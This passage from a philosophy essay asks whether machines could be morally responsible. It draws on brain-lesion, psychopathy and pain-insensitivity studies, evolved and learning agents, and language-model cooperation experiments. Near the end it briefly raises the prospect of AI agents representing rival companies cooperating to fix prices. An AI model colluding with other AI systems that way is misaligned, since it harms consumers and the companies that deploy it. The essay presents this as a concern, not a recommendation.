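Damasio explained this with the somatic marker hypothesis. When something turns out well or badly, the body reacts, for instance with a change in heart rate or slight sweating. *Decision Making Profile of Positive and Negative Anticipatory Skin Conductance Responders* describes how these reactions leave "markers" that return in similar situations and steer the person towards good options and away from bad ones. Damage to the ventromedial region prevents patients from using these signals, so they have to decide by reasoning alone.

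Damasio's group tested the idea with the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players start with $2,000 and draw 100 cards from four decks. According to *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease*, a 2022 review, decks A and B pay $100 a card and decks C and D only $50. But A and B also carry heavier losses, so ten cards from either cost the player $250 overall, while ten from C or D earn $250. In the group's experiments, healthy players gradually moved to the better decks and began to sweat slightly before choosing a bad one, but patients with ventromedial damage did neither.

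Critics doubt that bodily signals explain the difference. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* lists several objections, including that players may simply work out which decks are best and that it is unclear whether the emotion comes before or after the choice. Another problem involves deck B, which produces nine gains for every loss, so the one loss has to be about $1,250. *Immediate gain is long-term loss* points to a growing number of studies in which healthy players prefer this deck. If people with normal feelings make the same bad choice, a lack of feeling may not be why a patient makes it.

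Defenders of Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis reply that other kinds of evidence support it, and that he never meant bodily signals to replace reasoning. This is fair, but if the signals only assist reasoning, something else might be able to assist it too. The Iowa gambling task also tests prudence rather than moral conduct, since a player who chooses badly harms nobody else.

### Damage in infancy and in adulthood

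In 1999, Damasio and other neurologists at the University of Iowa described two young adults who had lived with prefrontal damage since infancy. A vehicle had run over the woman when she was 15 months old, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the man when he was three months old. Both seemed to recover well. By the age of three, however, the girl barely responded to punishment, and she later stole, lied constantly, attacked people and neglected her own baby. The boy's problems became serious after he left school, when he ran up debts, stole, assaulted people and ignored a child he had fathered. Neither showed any guilt. They had grown up in stable homes with attentive parents and well-behaved siblings, so a bad upbringing is unlikely to explain their behaviour.

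People who suffer similar damage as adults can usually still say what morality and social convention require, but they often fail to act on it. The Iowa group had studied more than 25 of them and found that they generally did not steal or attack others. The two people with early damage reasoned about moral dilemmas mainly in terms of avoiding punishment, as ten-year-olds typically do. Early damage therefore seems to impair moral knowledge as well as conduct, which suggests that the region is more important for acquiring that knowledge than for keeping it.

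It is less certain that this contribution is feeling. Both patients also did badly on a planning puzzle, and the woman had trouble using feedback to learn the rules of a card-sorting test. A child who learns poorly from feedback might fail to learn morality even with normal emotions. Both patients had normal skin responses to a sudden loud noise but lacked the warning response before a risky choice.

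Later work supports the contrast between early and late damage. According to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*, people with early damage made more self-serving judgments that broke moral rules or harmed others. One thought it would be fine to lie on a résumé or harm an annoying boss. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability*, a 2020 review, cites two other research teams who found that earlier damage leads to milder cognitive problems but worse social and moral reasoning.

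Treatment programmes did not help either of the 1999 patients. The neurologists nevertheless suggested that other parts of the brain might learn social rules if therapists changed the balance of reward and punishment. If that worked, even a human brain would have a second way to acquire moral knowledge.

### Moral judgment after adult damage

*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) compared six adults who had ventromedial damage with 12 patients who had damage elsewhere and 12 healthy people. Five of the six had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt. Everyone read 50 short scenarios and said whether they would take the action proposed in each.

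The groups gave similar answers when a scenario had no moral content or the harm was indirect, as in diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. The ventromedial patients also rejected every plainly selfish harm, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. They differed from the others on 13 harder cases, such as smothering a baby to save other people. Their odds of approving the harm were 4.7 times those of the healthy group, though this figure is imprecise because there were only six patients.

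Koenigs and colleagues conclude that some moral judgments depend on emotion. But the patients had not lost their moral knowledge, and many philosophers would defend the choice to sacrifice one life for several. The patients may have applied moral rules without feeling the aversion that makes other people hesitate. They had learned those rules before their injuries, when their feelings were presumably normal, so the experiment provides little evidence about someone who never had such feelings.

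*Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists several later studies with similar results, some in patients with dementia affecting the frontal lobes. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found the opposite in people with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory. These patients approved of sacrificing one person less often than healthy people did, and their skin showed more emotional arousal. Bodily arousal therefore seems to accompany a particular kind of answer, but this doesn't make that answer better.

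*Moral reasoning, moral decision‐making, and empathy in Korsakoff's syndrome* reports that patients in a few brain-injury studies made ordinary choices but gave less mature justifications for them. This weakness in justification bears more directly on answerability than a preference for saving the larger number of people does.

### Whether people with psychopathy know what is wrong

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes superficial charm, impulsiveness and a lack of empathy and guilt. The psychologist James Blair thinks it disrupts moral learning. *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy* explains his view that children learn not to hit because a victim's distress upsets them and so works as a punishment. A child who isn't troubled by other people's distress would miss this lesson. If Blair is right, people need a particular feeling to become responsible in the usual way.

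Blair's 1995 study tested whether people distinguish moral rules from conventions. Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, explains that even three-year-olds think talking in class would be acceptable if the teacher allowed it, but hitting would still be wrong. The psychopathic offenders in Blair's small sample did not reliably make this distinction. Surprisingly, they tended to say that breaking *any* rule was wrong, whatever an authority said. Offenders who want to appear reformed have a reason to answer that way.

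Aharoni and colleagues (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, gave 109 offenders a forced-choice version of the task, designed to make it harder to answer strategically. Total psychopathy scores did not predict performance, but IQ and a few individual traits did. *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders* (2010) compared 115 young male offenders and likewise found that those with high scores could make the distinction under normal rules, but they tended to see both kinds of wrongdoing as more permissible.

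In the Dutch study *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) gave 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men dilemmas from the same set that Koenigs and colleagues used. The three groups gave similar answers, even though the psychopathic offenders showed no significant rise in a stress hormone during a stressful test. The dilemmas measured what the men judged, not how much they cared, so the answers can't establish the second half of the title. Fourteen psychopathic offenders are also too few to rule out a modest difference in judgment.

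*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers was 0.16 for choices in dilemmas and 0.10 for moral reasoning. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that psychopathy accounts for, which is less than 3% for choices and about 1% for reasoning. Any loss of moral knowledge is therefore small, at least as these tests measure it.

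The tests may mostly measure whether people can state a rule. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, and finds that psychopathic traits do affect judgments about frightening people. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes a study that asked some participants what they themselves found acceptable and others what society would accept. People with more psychopathic traits seemed to differ in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

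These results suggest that someone can acquire most moral knowledge without the usual feelings, though the motivation to act on it seems harder to acquire. They don't refute Blair's account of how most children learn, because people with psychopathy may have learned the rules another way, such as by being told them.

### People who have never felt pain

Véliz argued that an agent who had never felt pleasure or pain could not respond to moral reasons. Nobody is known to lack both, but some people are born unable to feel physical pain. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, studied 12 of them. These patients were about as accurate as anyone else at rating how much various events would hurt other people and at recognising pain in faces. One of the events was having a tooth drilled without a painkiller (Neurocritic, 2006, *Misery and Empathy*).

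The patients had more trouble judging pain in video clips of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a bar, that left out the victim's face and cries. They rated the pain lower than the comparison group, who could feel pain, and found the clips less unpleasant to watch. Patients who scored higher on a test of emotional empathy gave higher pain ratings, but the comparison group showed no such link.

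In 2009, Danziger's team scanned the brains of 13 such patients and 13 other people as they watched injuries and pained faces. Jarrett (2009) reports in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* that two brain regions associated with pain became active in both groups. More activity in these regions went with more bodily arousal in the comparison group but not in the patients. Danziger suggests in Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine* that patients may relate the injuries they see to their own emotional pain.

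This supports Semler's claim that someone can have a useful concept of an experience they have never had. It is less of a problem for Véliz, who requires only some acquaintance with pleasure or pain, which these patients have. Their difficulty with the clips also suggests that a machine that knew about pain only from descriptions might do well when people said they were hurt but overlook injuries that nobody mentioned.

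People can sometimes learn through explanation what they would usually learn through pain. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl who bit her fingers as a baby without distress. By the age of five she had stopped, because adults had taught and reasoned with her. This is only one child, and she was learning to protect herself, not other people. She also became upset at the sight of blood, so her learning still involved feeling.

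### What is missing and what remains

All these patients have living, evolved bodies, and they have lost only some of their feelings. The boy with early brain damage had outbursts of anger, and people with psychopathy can enjoy a meal or dread prison. The studies therefore test whether particular feelings matter to moral conduct, but not whether a body does, so they do not affect a Jonas-style argument from metabolism.

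The studies also cannot show that a differently built mind would need guilt or sympathy, since people may depend on these only because human brains evolved to use them. The studies don't show that a mind could manage without any feeling either, because everyone in them who learned moral rules had at least some feelings to learn with.

### Whether people with psychopathy are responsible

Courts usually treat people with psychopathy as responsible. Marshall and colleagues describe this as the norm in American law, though some scholars argue that psychopathy should qualify for the insanity defence. *Moral responsibility in psychopathy* (Ramplin and Ayob, 2017) states that in English murder cases, the only defence likely to succeed for defendants with psychopathy is diminished responsibility, which reduces the crime to manslaughter.

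Philosophers disagree more widely. Some say that people with psychopathy cannot see moral reasons, much as colour-blind people cannot see certain colours. Levy argued in 2008 that people with psychopathy lack the moral knowledge that responsibility requires. Later studies make this harder to defend, but Levy now argues that people with psychopathy do not deserve full blame even if they know what morality requires. He reasons that someone who knows a rule against hurting people, but does not appreciate what being hurt means to the victim, expresses something less serious by breaking it.

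If people with psychopathy are fully responsible because they know the rules and could follow them, then a machine that knew the rules and could follow them would not be exempt from responsibility merely because it lacked guilt and empathy. Anyone who denies that the machine is responsible would have to point to something else that people with psychopathy have and the machine lacks, such as freedom they would mind losing.

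If the patients are instead exempt from responsibility because their moral knowledge is too shallow, then on Levy's argument a machine that felt nothing would probably be exempt for the same reason, unless Semler is right that it could understand harm without having felt any.

Psychopathic offenders might also be exempt from responsibility because their moral knowledge does not motivate them, but then the comparison with a machine is weaker. A psychopathic offender wants money or revenge, and concern for the victim does not restrain him. A machine like Semler's robot need not want either, and might reliably protect people. Whether it was exempt would depend on how reliably moral reasons changed its behavior.

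If Shoemaker is right that people with psychopathy are responsible in only some senses, the same might be true of a machine that knew moral rules but felt nothing. The machine would then have a different variant of responsibility, as the origin argument concludes, but a lack of evolutionary history could not define that variant, because some people would have the same one.

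## Experiments that evolve cooperation, norms and needs in machines

Patients with brain injuries or psychopathy lack one ingredient of moral life but keep most of the others. Researchers who build artificial agents can instead start with almost nothing and add kinship, punishment or bodily need. Their experiments take the first route to duplicating human responsibility, which is to repeat the process that produced it. So far, they have repeated only parts of that process.

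### Robots that evolved to share

In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) simulated small wheeled robots that foraged in groups of eight. Each robot had 33 genes, which set the 33 connection weights of its neural network. The robots had to push food items to a white wall. A robot could keep the reward for an item or give it up so that the other seven shared a reward equally. The first generation had random genes. After that, robots that earned more were more likely to pass on their genes, with some mutation and mixing.

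Under Hamilton's rule, sharing should spread when relatedness exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit. The researchers varied relatedness by filling the groups with different mixtures of clones. They combined five levels of relatedness with five cost-benefit ratios, and evolved 20 populations for each combination over 500 generations. The prediction always held. At a relatedness of about 0.25, for example, robots shared most of their food when the ratio was 0.01 but very little when it was 0.75. When relatedness equalled the ratio, sharing stayed close to its starting level of one half.

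The experiment reproduced natural selection and kinship, but the robots' altruism was very limited. One output of the robot's network determined who got the points for an item, and the robot pushed the item to the same wall either way. The robot could not recognise a relative, remember a cheat or refuse to share with one. The review *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes related experiments in which helping was more physical. Unrelated robots evolved to push light tokens by themselves, while related robots worked together to push tokens too heavy for one robot, at a cost to their own score.

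Cooperation between unrelated robots has been harder to evolve. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports simulations with populations of 100 robots, each paired with either a clone or an unrelated partner. After 500 generations, clones often helped each other. Robots with unrelated partners had become efficient foragers and helped less often than they would have by accident, so they were actively avoiding helping. Reciprocity did not evolve even in robots with a memory, because it required too many separate mutations. Human morality depends heavily on dealings with people who are not relatives, but these robots mainly evolved cooperation between relatives, which humans share with bees.

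### Learning what is forbidden

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, studied agents that learned during their lifetimes, through reinforcement learning. The agents foraged for berries, some of them poisonous. The poison took effect only after a delay, so agents had difficulty learning which berry had harmed them. When eating the poisonous berry was taboo, other agents punished anyone who ate it. The punishment came sooner than the illness, so agents learned to avoid the berry more easily.

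The researchers then added a taboo on a harmless berry. This "silly rule" made agents learn to punish and comply faster and more reliably, and improved their results in the middle stages of learning, probably because a second taboo gave them more practice at enforcing rules. Table manners may help children in a similar way, since they matter little in themselves but give children practice at following rules.

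These agents had norms and sanctions, which the evolved robots lacked. But the researchers chose the taboos, and the agents complied because punishment lowered their reward. None of the agents could ask why a berry was forbidden, whereas an agent that responded to reasons would have had a good objection to the ban on the harmless berry.

### Societies of language models

Experiments with language models start with agents that already have language. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) put 12 copies of a model into a game in which donors could give up some of their resources and recipients got twice that amount. Agents never met the same partner twice, but donors could see what the recipient had recently given to someone else. After 12 rounds, the richest half survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the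 process ran for ten generations.

Cooperation grew in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In those runs the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two, so a small difference at the start may have determined the outcome. Resources fell slightly in all five runs with GPT-4o. When donors could also give up some of their own resources to reduce a recipient's, Gemini 1.5 Flash agents did so in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer. Claude agents did so in 0.06% of encounters and tended to end up richer.

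Selection may not explain the increase in cooperation. New Claude agents often made the advice they inherited more generous, while new GPT-4o agents made it less so. Cooperation could therefore have risen or fallen even if survival had been random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this by adding a comparison condition without selection. Its agents also don't know the rules of their market, so they cannot succeed by planning for them.

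Newer models still tend to cooperate, but less reliably when most agents start out aggressive and moves sometimes go wrong. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. Strategies that scored well then spread through simulated populations of 12 agents. When the three attitudes started out equally common and no moves went wrong, cooperation won most often for ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and every move had a 10% chance of going wrong, aggression won between 52% and 77% of the time. It would have won 67% of the time by chance, so selection no longer favored cooperation much.

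Group size also matters. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users whose AI assistants followed either "collective" or "selfish" strategies written by language models. Users tended to copy the choices of higher earners. The table gives the results after 2,000 generations. Welfare ranges from the lowest total the group could earn (0%) to the highest (100%).

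| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a public good | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Averting a shared disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Some small groups consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and their success leads others to copy them. Such groups are much rarer when each group has 64 members. The agents were anonymous and could not talk to one another, so the simulation left out reputation and language, which probably helped humans cooperate in large groups.

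*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) simulates language-model agents living as prehistoric hunter-gatherers. Selection consistently favours cooperation in these simulations, and agents with a universal or reciprocal morality survive most reliably. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes agents that fish in a shared lake and propose norms for the group. When fish are plentiful, agents that start out altruistic sometimes catch too few and starve.

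Cooperation can also be a habit that has little to do with the situation. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave six players 40 units each and ten rounds to put a total of 120 into a shared pool. If they fell short, a catastrophe would destroy everyone's savings with a known probability. A player who contributes a fair share of 20 units keeps the other 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps, on average, 40 units times the chance of no catastrophe, so contributing is better for the group only when the risk is above one half.

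Four of the five models contributed about a fair share at every level of risk above zero. Four also contributed when the risk was zero, which cost them money and helped nobody. Several could identify which choice had the higher payoff at a given risk but hardly changed their choices. This is a poor sign for reasons-responsiveness, at least in this game, because the models did not act on a relevant consideration they had identified. Instructing the models that only their own payoff mattered reduced most models' pointless contributions.

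These models had already learned about fairness, promises and punishment from human writing, so their societies can test whether cooperative habits survive competition, but not whether selection would have produced those habits without that writing. The robots started without this knowledge, but they also made much less progress.

### Machines with needs

The agents in these games had only points to lose. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Damasio and his fellow neuroscientist Kingson Man argue that a machine might care about what it does if it had to keep itself in existence. They start from homeostasis, in which a system actively keeps its internal variables within the limits it needs to survive. Their proposed robots would have soft bodies full of sensors, so they could be damaged and detect the damage. Signals about the state of the body would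 then guide behaviour, much as feelings do in animals. Man and Damasio suggest two rules for such robots, to feel good and to feel empathy.

Reinforcement learning can give an agent a simple version of homeostasis. In Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin's 2014 approach, the agent has a "drive", which measures how far its body is from its ideal state, and its reward is the amount by which an action reduces the drive. Suppose a robot's ideal energy level is 50 and its drive is the square of the distance from 50. At an energy level of 30, the drive is 20², or 400. A meal worth 10 units raises its energy to 40 and lowers the drive to 100, so the reward is 300. A second meal raises its energy to 50 and lowers the drive to 0, so the reward is 100. A third raises its energy to 60 and the drive to 100, so the reward is −100.

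The same meal therefore gives a hungry robot a large reward and a full one a negative reward. The robot also loses reward by waiting. If it does nothing at 40 and uses up 2 units, its drive rises from 100 to 144 and its reward is −44. If later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones, the robot earns the most reward by staying as close to 50 as it can.

Naoto Yoshida and colleagues scaled up this method in *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis* (2024), using deep learning to train agents in simulated bodies. They compared several ways of calculating the reward and got the best results when they based it on the change in drive. The trained agents' behavior depended on their internal states. The method reproduces need, which the evolved robots lacked, but nothing in it would lead an agent to care about anyone else's needs.

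In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Yoshida and Man tested some agents that could observe a partner's internal state and others whose own internal states changed directly with the partner's. In three simple environments, agents helped only when the partner's distress affected their own well-being, not when they merely observed it.

Suppose the robot has an energy level of 50 and its partner has 30. If the robot gives away 10 units, its own drive rises from 0 to 100, so its reward is −100. Now suppose half the partner's drive is added to the robot's own. Before the gift, the robot's total drive is half of the partner's 400, or 200. Afterwards, it is the robot's own 100 plus half of the partner's 100, or 150, so giving earns a reward of 50.

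In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues compare an agent that knows about distress but is not moved by it to a common picture of psychopathy. They argue that engineers have concentrated on making machines recognise and imitate emotions, which could produce sociopathic behaviour, and that machines must themselves be vulnerable to be fully empathic. In *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (2025), Christov-Moore and others propose that a suitable agent must be part of its environment and must drift towards death unless it acts to prevent this. They suggest that such agents could learn to care for one another, but a need to survive could just as easily make an agent ruthless. In Yoshida and Man's experiment, the researchers built in the coupling that produced the help.

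### Three designs for a moral agent

In *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) want a robot's morality to develop from its own body and experience rather than from rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The robot would start with simulated hormones and internal variables that make some things good or bad for it. It would then learn from the people around it, as a child does, so robots with different upbringings would have different values.

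Balkenius and colleagues use the test case of a robot that sees one agent hit another. To respond well, the robot must notice the victim's cry, work out who caused it, feel something like anger or compassion, and predict whether stepping in would help. The design represents emotions as amounts of hope and relief, which count as positive, and fear and frustration, which count as negative. Shame works like fear, except that the robot expects blame or scorn from others. An agent with only this kind of shame would have no reason to behave well in secret, so it matters greatly whether the robot also learns compassion. Balkenius and colleagues think the design could lead to robots that feel guilt, but they describe how to build the parts and do not report a finished moral robot.

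Tomasello's *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025) recommends studying the succession of increasingly complex agents on the evolutionary line to humans. According to his book *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), early vertebrates pursued goals, early mammals could also imagine and compare possible actions, and great apes could reflect on their own decisions. Humans then began to make joint commitments, which are the starting point of his account of morality. Language models acquired these abilities in a very different order, since they learned to talk about joint commitments before they had goals or partners of their own. They may lack some of the foundations if each stage depends on the one before, but if the abilities just happened to evolve in that order, an engineer could build them in another.

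Gudmunsen proposes letting moral agents evolve in a simulated world, so that they can meet his condition on autonomy. Existing "artificial life" programs do not meet it. In one, Avida, simple digital organisms copy themselves with mutations and compete for resources. They have evolved to solve logical problems and to help organisms with similar genomes, but their designers chose the problems and made helping one of the possible mutations.

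Gudmunsen's world would have a varied and changing environment, so that no single way of life dominates permanently. Its simplified physics would allow bodies and brains to develop from something like cells. An automatic process would generate many such worlds, and the designers would have to choose one at random, because choosing a world for its promising inhabitants would reintroduce their influence into the agents' history.

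He expects organisms in such a world to evolve dispositions to help and eventually abilities like those of chimpanzees. Human-like moral concepts are much less certain to evolve, since they have done so only once. One of his solutions is to attach a language model to an artificial chimpanzee so that it can put its reasons into words and generalise from them. The resulting agent's motives would come from evolution, but most of its moral concepts and its ability to justify itself would come from human writing, so the proposal no longer relies only on repeating the evolutionary process.

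### Whether anything is at stake for the agent

When a simulated agent starves, the program usually starts another trial with the same network, which has learned from the failure. If selection eliminates a robot, someone can still reopen its file. These agents may therefore have no needs, only numbers that we call needs. Searle observed that a computer simulation of a fire does not burn anything down. A follower of Jonas would add that an organism falls apart if it stops meeting its needs, whereas the computer running Yoshida's agents keeps working even if they find no food.

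Searle's comparison is not decisive, because some simulations produce the real thing, as when a simulated calculator calculates. The dispute is about whether having a need is more like burning or calculating. Philosophers who think that minds consist in a certain organisation of functions will say calculating, but even they should doubt that one energy variable and a squared distance have the right organisation.

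Man and Damasio's soft robots avoid part of this problem because their bodies could really tear. Engineers might still copy a robot's memory every night and install it in a new body, but the robot may not need to face permanent death to have something at stake. If doctors could restore a person from last night's copy, it would still be wrong to torture that person today, and the person would still have something to fear. People have something at stake before they die because they can feel what happens to them. Giving a machine a homeostatic reward does not settle whether it can feel.

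### Cooperation without responsibility

Nobody would hold Waibel's robots morally responsible for sharing, or Köster's agents for punishing. Gudmunsen himself says that the helpful organisms in Avida do not match even the simplest animal morality. Such agents can cooperate and enforce rules, as honeybees do when they destroy one another's eggs, without the ability to respond to reasons that responsibility requires.

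The societies of language models come closest to answerability, but the models learned about justification from people. It would be a much stronger result if agents never exposed to human language began to ask one another for reasons, accepting some excuses and rejecting others, because that would show that evolution can produce answerability a second time. None of these experiments has produced such agents, but their short histories and simple worlds gave answerability little chance to appear, so the failure is only weak evidence that it is impossible.

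The experiments reproduce only a few parts of accountability. Agents can penalize each other, and a homeostatic agent will act to avoid a penalty, but the experiments don't establish whether such an agent could deserve one.

### Alien and hostile norms

Evolution has produced wasps that eat caterpillars alive as well as animals that share food. Gudmunsen answers the objection that he is generalising from Earth by arguing that cooperation should be useful in almost any complex environment. He says that it is common among very different species and that game theory explains why it is advantageous.

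Game theory also explains when cooperation brings no advantage. Gudmunsen accepts that organisms will not cooperate in a world where one can gain only at another's expense. The unrelated robots that avoided helping and the selfish assistants that took over in groups of 64 show that cooperation can also fail under much less extreme conditions. The evidence supports the weaker claim that selection can favour cooperation when relatives live together, groups are small or reputations are known.

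Cruz (2019), in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, gives another reason for optimism. He argues that any AI with intelligence as general as ours will need a body, and that life in a shared physical world will give it the foundations of human morality, which are coordination, sociality and the recognition of shared resources. He expects its values to differ from ours no more than those of human cultures differ from each other. Language models already do a wide range of open-ended work without bodies, which counts against the claim that general intelligence needs one. An AI whose values fell within the human range could also still be dangerous, since human cultures with all these foundations have kept slaves and wiped out their neighbours.

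Norms that make agents cooperate do not necessarily protect anyone else. Vallinder and Hughes point out that we would not want AI agents representing rival companies to cooperate by fixing prices. An evolved population could be loyal and fair among its own members and still kill people, as Darwin's imagined bees kill their brothers.

This is an objection to making such agents, but agents with alien norms might still be answerable for what they did, and we might have good reason to blame them. Gudmunsen hopes for some difference from human norms, because he thinks a non-human moral viewpoint could expose human biases. But his method makes the danger hard to control. If designers removed every hostile population, they would become a major cause of how the survivors behaved. By his own condition, the agents could then lose their autonomy, and they would deserve less credit for good conduct the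 more carefully the designers had selected for it.

### The cost of making machines that can suffer

If accountability requires the ability to suffer, anyone who wants an accountable machine has to build one that can suffer. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues against building such machines. In Gudmunsen's summary, she holds that advanced artificial systems would probably be moral patients, and that we would have duties to them that would be hard to recognise and fulfil. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger goes further in *Artificial Suffering* (2021), calling for a ban until 2050 on research that aims to create conscious machines or knowingly risks doing so. He fears that such research could cause suffering on an enormous scale before anyone knew how to detect it.

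Evolution makes this worry more serious because it produces many individuals and discards most of them. Waibel and colleagues evolved 500 populations of 1,600 robots for 500 generations, which comes to 400 million simulated robots. We have no reason to think that robots with 33 connection weights felt anything. But a project that evolved creatures like chimpanzees would probably need far more individuals, and many would starve or be killed by competitors. Gudmunsen advises the designers to behave like gods who do not intervene, which would be cruel if the creatures could suffer.

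Creating an evolving world whose inhabitants will suffer differs from having children, although children will suffer too and few people think it wrong to have them. Parents usually expect their child to have a good life and intend to look after it. The world's designers could promise neither, and might not know which of its inhabitants had feelings.

Christov-Moore and colleagues can reply that powerful machines without empathy are dangerous too. That is a good reason to make machines that reliably respond to distress, but it justifies making machines that feel distress only if no other method works. Another method may work, since Yoshida and Man's agents began to help once a partner's state changed a number in their own reward. If Semler is right that an agent can respond to moral reasons without consciousness, engineers could pursue good conduct, and perhaps answerability, without taking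 the risk of artificial suffering that worries Metzinger. They would have to take that risk if they wanted a machine that deserved to suffer for what it had done.

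## Whether training by deep learning can do the work of evolution

Nobody has evolved anything like an artificial chimpanzee, but companies train language models that can discuss promises, excuses and blame. According to premise 3 of the origin argument, these systems lack, and cannot be given, either the history behind human responsibility or something that only this history can produce. Language models did not evolve by natural selection, but gradient descent also builds complex abilities through many small changes, without anyone planning each part, so it might produce some of the same abilities.

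### One step of each process

Suppose that a population contains two variants of an animal, A and B. If A's share of the population is *p*, and *f*<sub>A</sub> and *f*<sub>B</sub> are the fitnesses of the two variants (how many offspring each leaves on average), then A's share in the next generation is

*p*′ = *p* *f*<sub>A</sub> / (*p* *f*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *p*) *f*<sub>B</sub>)

If A starts with a share of 0.5 and has a fitness of 1.2, and B has a fitness of 0.8, the top of the fraction is 0.6 and the bottom is 1, so A's share rises to 0.6.

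Gradient descent changes a weight *w* by moving it against the slope of the error, which engineers call the loss:

*w*′ = *w* − *η* × (slope of the loss at *w*)

Here *η* is the step size. If the loss is (*w* − 1)², its slope is 2(*w* − 1), which is −1 when the weight *w* is 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the weight also moves to 0.6.

The two results match only because of the numbers in the example. After another step, A's share is about 0.69 and the weight is 0.68. A more important difference is that if no animal carries variant A, its share stays at zero until a mutation produces it, whereas a weight of zero moves straight to 0.2. Selection can only multiply variants that already exist, while gradient descent calculates which direction is better and can move to an untried value.

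Random mutation can still produce the same result as gradient descent. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020), Whitelam, Selin and colleagues analysed a procedure that changes every weight in a network by a small random amount, then keeps or rejects the whole change depending on how it affects the loss. They proved that as the mutations become vanishingly small, this procedure becomes equivalent to gradient descent with random noise added. Averaging over many runs removes the noise.

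In tests with mutations of ordinary size, the average of 1,000 mutation runs closely followed gradient descent in a network with 90 weights, as did the average of 100 runs in a network with 7,489 weights. The match got worse as the mutations got larger. These networks are tiny compared with the language model DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights, but the proof applies to a network of any design.

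This makes it hard to argue that gradient descent could never find what blind mutation finds. But Whitelam and colleagues studied a single network with a fixed loss, and human evolution was far more complicated than that. They note that more complicated schemes, such as those with populations of communicating networks, do not correspond to simple gradient descent.

### Populations, death and the standard of success

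Gradient descent is not natural selection in the biological sense. Jeler's *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection* compares definitions that require differences in fitness with definitions that require a trait to affect reproductive success. A network in training does not reproduce, so its training meets neither definition.

A network's lack of a population may matter more than its lack of offspring. In a population, the best way to behave depends on what others do. Sharing food benefits the sharer when partners remember who shared, and in Tomasello's account this is how our ancestors came to treat each other as equals. A network that learns from a fixed set of examples has no partners whose reactions could change which behavior is best. It can still learn how people treat their partners if the examples describe this.

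Training also has no close counterpart to death. An animal with a harmful mutation may die, and the population continues without it, whereas a network that makes an error is adjusted and training continues. In this respect training is more like learning during a lifetime, although it starts from arbitrary weights and so must also supply what an infant inherits. Death itself seems unimportant for reasons-responsiveness, since an immortal person could still see why a promise should be kept. It matters more if, as Jonas holds, an agent's purposes come from its need to stay alive.

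People choose the loss function used to train a network, but nobody chose the standard for natural selection. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) observe that people also specify most of the goals of today's AI agents, but think that agency does not require this. They treat agency as a functional kind, made up of connected capacities such as representing the environment, pursuing goals, planning and learning from feedback. A sponge larva looking for a place to settle on a reef has a little agency in this sense, and so does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room.

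### What each stage of training could instil

*From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes how developers now train a language model. They first pre-train it to predict large amounts of text from the web, then train it on higher-quality text and worked examples of reasoning. After that, they use reinforcement learning on tasks in roughly a million environments.

Developers also tune models on people's preferences. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, people first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. Others compared the model's answers, and a second network learned from these comparisons to predict which answers people would prefer. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train the model to produce answers that the second network scored highly.

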